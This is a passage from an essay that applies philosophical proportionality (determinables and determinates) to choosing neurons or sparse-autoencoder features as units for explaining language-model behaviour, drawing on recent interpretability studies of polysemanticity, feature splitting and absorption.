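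Binning reduces this problem but makes the score depend on bin size. Marrow and colleagues found that changing the number of bins changed the effective information, although the way it rose and fell with a connection's weight stayed much the same. Scores computed with different bins are therefore not comparable. Even coarse bins still require large samples. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), a standard estimate from 1,000 samples began to fall short of the true entropy at about eight two-valued units, and it could never exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

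It therefore seems unwise to use PROP to rank the 256 numbers in head 7's output against "plural", since the entropy of the full output would mostly reflect the sample and the bins. Researchers can more easily estimate how much information about the effect the coarse variable loses. Gebharter and Eronen show that Woodward's conditional irrelevance amounts to a loss of zero. Researchers can test for a loss by patching in the head's output from many plural sentences. They can also measure interchange accuracy, the share of activation swaps that change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Neither method requires an estimate of the full output's entropy.

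## Neurons as the unit of explanation

Neurons are attractive units of explanation because they are parts of the network itself, so an experimenter can read or overwrite their activations without training a second network. The contributions of a layer's neurons also add up to the MLP's output (plus a constant in some models), leaving no unexplained error term. In the early 2020s, many interpretability researchers nevertheless moved away from neurons, mainly because many neurons seemed polysemantic.

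One argument against neurons as the unit of explanation is that they can fail proportionality in two ways. Suppose a neuron fires on Korean text and also on web requests. Its firing is then not enough to determine what the model will write next. If the network also spreads each concept over many neurons, the model would probably have written the same word with this one switched off, so the behaviour does not require it. The neuron would be like a colour word that covers both scarlet and cyan, which doesn't help explain why Sophie the pigeon pecks at one and ignores the other.

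Polysemanticity alone doesn't show that neurons are the wrong unit of explanation. Proportionality applies to a specified range of inputs, and the Pythia-1b experiment used only English sentences. A neuron that tracked plural subjects in those sentences could help explain the verb even if it also fired on Korean. A neuron with backups is still a cause, just as Suzy's throw is still a cause when Billy stands ready with his own rock. The argument against neurons needs evidence that they mix unrelated inputs within the range someone wants to explain, and that single neurons rarely make much difference within that range.

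### Cat faces, cars and Korean text

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recounts how such cases shaped the field. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took as a sign of superposition. They could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that early researchers studied most.

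Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described a neuron in a single-layer model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When a rater scored the model's neurons on a scale that went up to 14, the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

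Researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders and studying their features instead of neurons. Many still regard neurons as a problem to work around. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread and proposes a system of several AI agents to explain neurons that respond to more than one concept.

### Rereading the classic cases

Cammarata now thinks that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence. On the superposition reading, the image model spread its car feature across dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Some later neuron should therefore detect that combination and turn it back into a car feature. According to Cammarata, none does, and nobody has published a second circuit with the required structure.

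Cammarata blames flaws in InceptionV1's architecture for its unreadable last layer, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. Engineers have since changed how they build such networks to help deep layers learn. In a network with those changes but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars, much as a larger learned dictionary splits one feature into several.

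This effect of size is a problem for treating neurons as the natural grain of explanation. A neuron for cars and a neuron for one kind of car may be equally easy to interpret, but they differ in specificity, roughly as red and scarlet do. If someone asks why a large classifier recognised a car at all, its neurons for particular kinds of car may be too specific. How finely a network's neurons divide up cars depends on the network's size, and may not match the level of detail the question calls for.

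Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting things during training that are related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects are unrelated.

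Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

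### What makes a neuron fire and what it contributes

In Llama, Qwen and many other recent models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream x and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron adds a × w to the stream, where w is its fixed output vector. SiLU, applied to the first sum, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, so the first sum works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second sum sets the sign of a, and a negative a makes the neuron write in the direction of −w instead of w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

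Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in Anthropic's Fellows Program, describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John", though it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. It adds "John" through its negative activations, the only ones that occur with its gate open. An automated description of when the neuron activates, the kind that much of the earlier work relied on, doesn't mention "John".

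Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron appeared to have several unrelated functions, but in many of the passages that gave this impression, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used to classify its contexts used only the preceding text.

Which of the two matters for proportionality depends on the effect we want to explain. If we want to explain why the model wrote "John", the neuron's activation is the candidate cause. Later layers receive only a × w from this neuron, so given that contribution, whether hackers or evangelists set it off makes no further difference through this route. The different triggers are then like different shades of red. If we want to explain why the neuron fired, or to know whether its firing shows that the text is about religion, the triggers matter and "John" is the wrong description. A list of unrelated triggers is therefore weak evidence about whether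 a neuron is a good cause to cite for an output.

A neuron can make the same contribution in two prompts without having the same effect on the answer. The same push towards "John" could decide the answer in one prompt and be outweighed by other neurons in another. This matters for proportionality because other details of the network's state may still change the outcome when the neuron's value is fixed, so an experimenter has to check the contribution in context.

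Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what neurons contribute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to show which concepts a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how a small change in each number at one point in the network changes each number at a later point. The J-lens averages many such tables, taken at different positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions give very noisy values that corrupt the average. They improved the lens by fitting a separate table to each cluster of similar activations and, in practice, mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readouts.

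Using this method and switching neurons off, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and a very different one when it is negative. "It was active" is then too coarse a cause, because it covers states with different effects. The neuron in Gemma 2B that promotes "are" when positive and "is" when negative has this problem, even though both signs concern grammatical number. The proportionate variable there is the signed activation.

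They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This makes it more plausible that neurons in different layers can contribute to one concept, and gives experimenters a way to compare those neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest evidence for neurons as parts of circuits comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared neurons directly with dictionary features. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. To measure faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. They also measured completeness, which is how much of the verb preference remains when only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

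A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text, came close to both ideals. Circuits built from dictionary features were no smaller for the same performance. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because many of those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of neuron activations. Each entry sums contributions from every neuron in the layer. Switching to the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

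The rest of the gap came from the search method. Testing every neuron by patching would take too long, so researchers estimate its influence as

(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the activation on the sentence x or its partner x′, and the derivative says how quickly the verb preference m changes with a. Arora and colleagues first averaged this derivative over ten steps between the two activations, and neurons still came out somewhat behind features. They then calculated it once in a simplified copy of the model that holds parts of the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that sentence. Neurons caught up, although the final tests still ran on the original model. The apparent superiority of features had therefore been due partly to the way researchers searched for neurons.

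Both factors in the estimate matter. In *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B that took about 20 hours, neither a large change in activation nor a large derivative was enough by itself to identify neurons that could transfer a behaviour from one prompt to another. The neurons that could were often interpretable.

Equal size removes one reason for preferring features, but it does not make neurons the right grain. A circuit of 200 neurons is hard to take in, and the connections between them are even harder. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections for a circuit to pass 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways of grouping neurons, and a group with one label is already a coarser variable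 than a single neuron.

### How much of a neuron's activity matters

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a single mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by 2.9%, the figure testingthewaters discusses.

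The experiment is a partial test of conditional irrelevance. If setting all the weak activations to zero does little harm to the network's performance, then their exact values make little difference once the strong ones are fixed, at least on average, and an explanation of most predictions could leave those values out.

The result depends on what one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that, under the same rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the count includes an expert that processes every token and that Goodfire left untouched. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. inneratom-ai also ran the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

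| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%) but a larger number, so an explanation that is "sparse" as a share of the model can still be long. This one uses 286,000 neurons and the agreement circuit uses 200, largely because they explain different things. Keeping the loss down requires preserving the probability of whatever token comes next in ordinary text, while the circuit only has to preserve a preference between two verb forms.

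Tigges and colleagues also asked how many roles a neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. "The Colorado neuron fired" may be a good description for most purposes, but it could be badly wrong for a sentence about a tornado, and the error would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

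AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model that read the description could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If the neuron fired in one passage in a thousand, and the judge was right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage, the judge would pick out about 51 passages in every thousand, and the neuron would have fired in only about one of them.

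A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with values a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could in principle repair. A description is a coarser variable than the activation it summarises, and the remaining 27% is a direct estimate of what the description leaves out. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they understood at least what activates a neuron most.

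### Readable neurons and facts that many neurons share

A person can understand a neuron well even if it is not a proportionate cause of anything they want to explain. For example, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer, "Austin", to 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, including "Dallas", "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then steered each cluster by multiplying its activations by a chosen number.

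Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "say a capital" cluster also changed the top answer. Steering the six "state" neurons did not, although their descriptions fit the question as well as the other neurons' descriptions did. The "state" neurons might affect the probability of "Austin", or matter if the question were about countries, but they do not explain why the model's top answer was "Austin".

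Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" cluster could flip the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So a single neuron can be a good explanation of why the model said Austin rather than Texas, but it is a poor explanation of why the model said Austin rather than Sacramento, for which the "Texas" neurons are better candidates.

Facts are usually harder to change. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This answers the objection that a distributed fact must be unintelligible, but not the objection that no single neuron is required for the behaviour.

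Suppose five neurons each add 1 unit along a direction that favours "Austin", and the model answers correctly whenever the total is above 2. Switching off any two leaves 3 and the answer stays the same; switching off a third makes it wrong. All five might be perfectly readable. The answer nevertheless depends on the total

s = Σ aₖ (wₖ · d)

where d is the direction and each term is one neuron's contribution along it. Different combinations of neurons can give the same s, and if only s affects the answer, then which neurons supplied it is surplus detail.

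Merging contributions this way is legitimate only if the neurons affect the answer through a common route, but Shone and Dunlap also find that models recall facts through several paths. One path might run from Dallas to Texas to Austin while another links Dallas directly to Austin, and each would need its own total. Researchers can then use the readable neurons to work out which contributions belong together.

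### Results from one collection of text

The claims about sparsity, modes and single jobs are all based on particular text, and testingthewaters proposes the demanding standard that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. "The Colorado neuron fired" adds little if the prompt mentions Colorado, but it would add a good deal if the prompt didn't, or if the model then behaved oddly. testingthewaters therefore also calls for tests on strings known to make models behave strangely and on system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model.

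The worry is reasonable, though nobody has yet shown that neurons become unreadable on such text. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits come from four templates, so they provide little evidence about other constructions.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because each one processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two of these models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their selectivity comes from the sorting of tokens. If so, an explanation that cites only a neuron's firing leaves out the router's choice of expert, which is part of the cause. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

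### Checking whether a neuron is proportionate

Someone who wants to cite a neuron in an explanation can first specify what they want to explain and the range of inputs, then check the neuron in four steps.

1. **Activation contexts.** Collect passages in which the neuron fires, at several strengths and separately for each sign. Include unusual text, and look at the words that follow as well as those that came before.
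2. **Output effect.** Find out which words or later neurons the contribution a × w favours. The J-lens gives an average effect, so check the prediction in the sentences that the question is about.
3. **Ablation.** Replace the activation with a value that preserves whatever the question takes as given, and measure the effect. Repeat this with likely backups disabled. If the neuron has several modes, test each of them.
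4. **Replacement.** Switch the neuron off and make up the loss with another neuron that has a similar output effect.

Replacement tests whether the neuron's identity matters. To replace neuron i with neuron j along a direction d, the experimenter raises j's activation by

aᵢ (wᵢ · d) / (wⱼ · d)

Suppose neuron i has an activation of 2 and its output vector has a component of 0.6 along d, while j's component is 0.4. To replace i's contribution, j's activation must rise by 3. As a control, the experimenter should raise the activation of a neuron with no component along d, which is not expected to restore the behaviour. It is best to try several substitutes, including some in nearby layers, because a neuron in a later layer cannot affect earlier computation.

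The eight late neurons in Pythia-1b that raise or lower "are" and "is" would be good candidates for this test. If the verb preference recovers no matter which of them supplies the push, the proportionate cause is the total push along that direction, and naming a neuron adds detail that the preference does not depend on. If it recovers only with the original neuron, then either something else in that neuron's output or its position in the network matters, and the explanation should still name the neuron.

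## Dictionary features and the choice of dictionary size

A network has a fixed number of neurons, but whoever trains a sparse autoencoder on it chooses how many features the dictionary has. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The choice of size therefore partly determines the grain of an explanation before anyone runs an experiment.

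### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x by a weighted sum of feature directions, x̂. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖v₁‖ + f₂‖v₂‖ + …)

as small as possible on average, where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers choose the weight λ, which determines how much error they accept in return for a sparser description. Some later designs drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active.

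Neither term in the training loss depends on what the network goes on to do with x. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the features' effects on the output can therefore serve as an independent check. For the same reason, nothing in the training makes a feature proportionate to any particular effect.

The penalty helps explain why larger dictionaries have more specific features. Suppose the network represents a comma as p + c, where p is a direction shared by all punctuation marks and c is a direction for commas alone. Full stops and question marks are likewise represented as p plus a direction of their own, and all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with only one entry for punctuation can capture p fairly well, but that entry can't distinguish one mark from another.

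With four entries available, the dictionary could have one for p and one for each mark's own direction. Two features would then be active on a comma, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. But a single feature pointing along p + c reconstructs the comma just as well, with a penalty of only √2 λ (about 1.41λ). Three such features, one for each mark, reconstruct all three marks with a lower penalty, and the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation in general.

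### One base64 feature, then three, then many

Bricken and colleagues named this effect feature splitting. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of several sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of characters. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits. The third was harder to identify, but the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

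Some splits correspond to differences in what the model writes next. The feature for digits supports a digit as the next token much less than the feature for letters does, probably because the model's tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose supports words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific feature for "the" in machine learning prose supports "dataset" and "classifier". The general feature could explain why the model wrote a technical noun rather than an everyday one, but we would need the specific feature to explain why it wrote "dataset" rather than "theorem".

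The following year, Templeton and colleagues found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model.

| Features in the dictionary | Never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| About 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| About 34 million | 65% | 11 |

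A dictionary's stated size can be misleading. As the middle column shows, only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active in the sample. The number of active features is a better guide to which concepts have a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one over the number of active features. By this estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion active features.

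The absence of a feature from the dictionary doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Broader features can also combine to identify something that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

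### Are the splits like shades of red?

Yablo's definition of proportionality would apply directly to split features if they were related to the original feature as scarlet and crimson are to red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several properties of that relation, and we can check three of them for split features. First, anything scarlet is also red. Second, nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at the same time. Third, scarlet differs from crimson in colour itself, not in some independent property. Shape, for example, is independent of colour, so a red square is more specific than a red thing, but being square is not a way of being red.

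The table applies these marks to the features' descriptions.

| General feature | More specific features | Does each imply the general one? | Do they exclude each other? | Do they differ in the respect it names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation mark | Comma, full stop, question mark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base64 | Letters, digits, strings that encode text | Yes | Only letters and digits | No |
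| Starts with L | Capital L, small l | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Blue | Blue square, blue circle | Yes | Yes | No |

Punctuation fits well, but base64 doesn't, because a base64 string that encodes text can contain both letters and digits, so two of the base64 features could reasonably fire on the same character. The sparsity penalty discourages such overlaps but doesn't prevent them. The overlap may not be decisive, since the encyclopedia mentions possible exceptions to mutual exclusion, such as a sauce that is both sweet and sour. A bigger problem is that the base64 features differ in the kind of character or in what the string encodes, and neither is a way of being base64.

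The features for L come from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which reports one for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Any letter can be a capital, so "starts with capital L" may just combine two independent facts, the letter and its case, even though the two features look like different ways of starting with L. "Blue square" is a clearer example of combination, since it joins a color and a shape.

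Combinations also fall under more than one broader property. *Crimson brain, red mind* holds that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. This must mean more than one *unrelated* determinable, because scarlet falls under both red and coloured. A blue square falls under blue and square, which are unrelated. Similarly, when Bricken and colleagues traced features for technical writing across dictionary sizes, the features did not form a tree, because those in a smaller dictionary could both split and merge to form those in the next.

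Only some splits form a determinable–determinate hierarchy, so a researcher can't assume that a feature from a larger dictionary is a finer description of the same thing.

### When the general feature stops firing

Features may not form a clean hierarchy even when the concepts do. Chanin and colleagues examined a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S and fired on most of them, but not on "short". Feature 1085 fired on variants of that word instead.

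Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. In the comma example, a dictionary can keep a feature for p, which fires on most punctuation, and add one along p + c for commas. If both fired on a comma, p would be represented twice. The sparsity penalty is lower if the general feature does not fire on commas, so it becomes a feature for "punctuation except commas".

The researchers reproduced this with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that this absorption lowers the training loss when features form such a hierarchy.

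A word that meant "red, but not scarlet" would correctly explain why Sophie pecks at crimson targets, but not why she also pecks at scarlet ones. Saying that the model knows a word starts with S because "feature 6510 fired" has the same defect. It leaves out other cases in which the model knows this, and the feature's usual description doesn't mention them.

The gap is in the dictionary and may not be in the network. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activations, still classified "short" as starting with S, and the model could still spell it. The letter information had become part of the feature for "short".

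Absorption occurred in every autoencoder Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common with larger dictionaries and with fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which the general features are completely inactive and a single specific feature has by far the largest effect.

The number of features that can be active at once also matters, independently of absorption. When few could be active, the features for first letters seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Allowing many to be active made them miss fewer of the right words but fire on more of the wrong ones. No setting did as well as the linear probe, so changing the dictionary's size or sparsity can't be relied on to produce a clean general feature.

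### Is there a correct set of features?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, dictionaries of different sizes would describe the same set at different levels of detail.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against this view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction adds information that was missing, while one that worsens it duplicates information the dictionary already represents.

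Features were classified by how closely their directions matched across dictionaries, because testing every combination would have taken too long. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these features fired on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's errors were 2.52 and 2.23.

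A larger dictionary therefore adds two kinds of feature. Some describe the same state more finely, as when we call a red target scarlet. Others describe something the smaller dictionary left out, as when we record the target's size as well as its colour. If the explanation improves, the reason could be either the finer grain or the wider coverage.

Leask and colleagues also looked for parts inside features by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions from a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

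This is good evidence that many features are combinations, but it doesn't show that the parts are the real units. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it is also trained to favor sparse descriptions. A feature can be divisible and still be a good cause. If a model writes "relativity" after Einstein's name but not after other German scientists' names, "Einstein" may fit that effect better than any of its parts.

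The dispute matters less for proportionality than it may seem to, because even if researchers found a complete set of atomic features, those features could be too specific for many questions, just as the exact shade is too specific to explain Sophie's peck. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Proportionality adds a reason to expect the best size to vary, since different effects depend on different amounts of detail.

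### Nested dictionaries

A dictionary that kept both the general and the specific features would make it easier to compare them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed one, named after Russian nesting dolls. They order the features and train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. The main part of the objective is

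‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and x̂ₙ uses all the features. In their largest experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the five dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features.

Each dictionary has to reconstruct x using only its own features, which removes much of the incentive for absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for p but none for commas. Its squared error on a comma is 1 if the p feature is active, since only c is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. A comma feature in a larger dictionary can't reduce the smallest dictionary's error, so the p feature has to keep firing on commas to keep that error low.

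The following results compare nested dictionaries with ordinary ones when about 40 features were active on each token.

| Measure | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of absorption for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss of accuracy was small, although training took about 50% longer. In a separate model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary's feature for female words had stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue". The nested dictionary also had features for the two names, but its general feature still fired on them. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption come from short-sighted training objectives rather than from fundamental limits of autoencoders.

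The claim seems right about absorption, at least for first letters, where the researchers measured it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also says that nesting substantially reduces these problems but doesn't fully resolve them. Researchers choose the number and sizes of the nested dictionaries for training, so the levels may not match any in the network.

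A dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that produced them, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Nested dictionaries and two other designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The best design recovered 43%. The directions occurred independently, with no hierarchy, so the experiment did not test the problem that nesting was meant to solve.

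### Readable features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a clear description of a feature, such as "fires on words about the future", is evidence that the network uses the concept described. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to predict where the feature would fire.

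In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. The difference between random and trained networks was clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. But features from a random copy of the largest Pythia model still received readable descriptions, even though that copy had learned nothing about language.

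The scores for random networks probably come from the text itself. A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and a feature in a later layer can respond to what remains of that vector. When Heap and colleagues replaced the starting vectors with new random noise at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. Features from random networks also tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that such scores can't establish whether autoencoders find anything meaningful in trained networks.

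Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they kept every feature's direction close to a random starting direction throughout training. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder. On a test of causal editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In that test, an experimenter tries to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French.

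These directions were only partly random, because training could adjust them. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which left up to 36% of a direction's squared length for training to determine. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing test also trains a mask that selects which features to transfer, so a high score shows that some set of features can produce the edit, not that any one feature with a good description is responsible.

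A readable description of when a feature fires establishes only a correlation. Even an effect under intervention is weak evidence, since changing a feature in a random network will usually change that network's output too. The experimenter should name the expected effect in advance and compare the feature with a control, such as a random direction changed by the same amount. If the control produces the expected effect just as strongly, the feature's description adds nothing to the explanation.

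### Choosing a size for the question

The choice of dictionary should start from the outcome to be explained and the alternative it is contrasted with. If one feature fires in cases whose outcomes the explanation must distinguish, the dictionary is too coarse or lacks a feature for whatever makes the difference. If several features have the same effect on the outcome, the dictionary is finer than the explanation requires.

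A dictionary that is too fine is easier to correct than one that is too coarse, because a researcher can group its features without training a new dictionary. Features from one layer's dictionary add to the same vector, so grouping them by their contribution along one direction meets the requirement that they share a common route. A dictionary that is too coarse needs more features, and the relation between frequency and dictionary size suggests how many. The features' descriptions don't reveal either fault, so a researcher has to intervene on the general feature and on the features it splits into, and compare the effects.

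Suppose someone asks why Gemma 2 2B gives S, rather than another letter, as the first letter of "short". One candidate cause is that the word starts with S, which corresponds to red. The other is that the word is "short", which corresponds to scarlet.

Reading the active features would favour the specific answer, since feature 1085 fires and feature 6510 doesn't. Chanin and colleagues' first intervention seems to support this, because ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other feature did. On their own, these results would suggest that the word's identity explains the answer.

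They then removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085 and ablated only what was left, which no longer had a significant effect. For this question, only the feature's contribution along the letter direction mattered. As in the example of five neurons that favour "Austin", the proportionate variable is the total along that direction, here summed over features. On most words that start with S, feature 6510 supplies much of this total. Feature 1085 points only about a fifth as much along the letter direction, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. The answer depends little on which feature supplies the contribution, just as Sophie's response does not depend on the shade of red.

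This experiment also bears on whether "short" is a determinate of "starts with S", as scarlet is of red. An experimenter can remove the letter direction from feature 1085 and leave the rest of the feature, which is impossible with the red in a scarlet target. So in the dictionary, "short" is a combination of separable parts, even though every occurrence of the word starts with S.

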